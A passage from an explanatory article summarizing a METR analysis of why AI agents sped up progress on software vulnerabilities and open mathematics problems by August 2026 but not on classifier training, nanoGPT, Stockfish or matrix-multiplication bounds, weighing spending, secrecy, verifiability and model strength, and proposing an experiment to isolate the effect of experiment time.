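METR's other comparisons weaken the case that experiments alone explain the contrast, because several of the problems with no clear acceleration by August needed very little experimental time.

| Field | How people test an idea | Change by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | Examine and run the program | Sharp acceleration |
| Open problems in mathematics | Check a proof or counterexample | Likely acceleration |
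| Theoretical limits on fast matrix multiplication | Check a proof | None |
| Training an image classifier (CIFAR-10) | Train it for about two seconds | No clear change |
| Training a small language model (nanoGPT) | Train it on fixed hardware | No clear change |
| The chess program Stockfish | Play 20,000 games | None |

An AI system cut the record training time for the image classifier, 2.59 seconds, by about 23%, but METR did not consider this unusually large by historical standards. A shortage of chips or time is unlikely to explain the lack of a larger gain, because an agent could run thousands of such experiments in a day. The classifier may have little room left for improvement. Progress on matrix multiplication, which is pure mathematics, had not accelerated either.

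METR suggests that the amount people spend on AI could explain some of the variation. Anthropic has promised up to $100 million in computing credits for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. Solving a famous open problem in mathematics can bring a company publicity, whereas few people would notice a slightly faster chess program. The Open Problems Project, a less famous list of 78 problems in computational geometry, had no solutions credited to AI by August.

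Secrecy may also hide progress in AI research. Laboratories have good reason to keep better training methods secret, but they get no credit for solving a famous problem until they publish the solution. Anthropic has limited how much its public Fable 5 model can help with frontier AI development, as Willison describes, so outsiders may be improving AI training more slowly than the laboratories are. METR's note also predates most of the autumn's results in mathematics, so the other fields may have sped up since.

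Mathematical answers are also easier to trust than experimental results. Anyone can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with algebra, whereas a measured improvement in a language model may be due to luck.

Software security shows that the value of an easy check also has limits. Developers of the file-transfer program cURL disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 by 24 June 2026, about eight times the 2025 rate. But across all software, disclosed vulnerabilities rose 45% in the first half of 2026, while those known to have been exploited by attackers rose only 10%, according to figures METR quotes from the security company VulnCheck. Many of the new discoveries may be minor, though attackers can also take months or years to exploit a vulnerability.

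Separate open problems are also easy to work on in parallel, like the lemmas of a formal proof, whereas improvements to a language model have to work in combination with each other. A population of agents could therefore solve dozens of unrelated problems without speeding up improvement of a single AI system by the same factor.

Finally, much of the jump in mathematics came as laboratories introduced stronger models, and one strong model may solve a problem that a million copies of a weaker one could not. METR quotes Anthropic's account of a staff member, not a mathematician, who asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR cautions that such accounts can hide the expertise that goes into choosing problems, training the model and checking its answers. Still, the example is stronger evidence of the model's ability than of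 the benefits of a large community of agents.

A laboratory could isolate the effect of experiments by giving the same model, with the same thinking budget, a range of AI research problems whose experiments take a second, an hour or a week. The problems would need similar room for improvement and equally reliable scores. If progress slowed sharply as the experiments got longer, waiting for results would be the likely cause. The laboratory could then repeat the test with more copies of the model, and again with a stronger model, to see which helped more.
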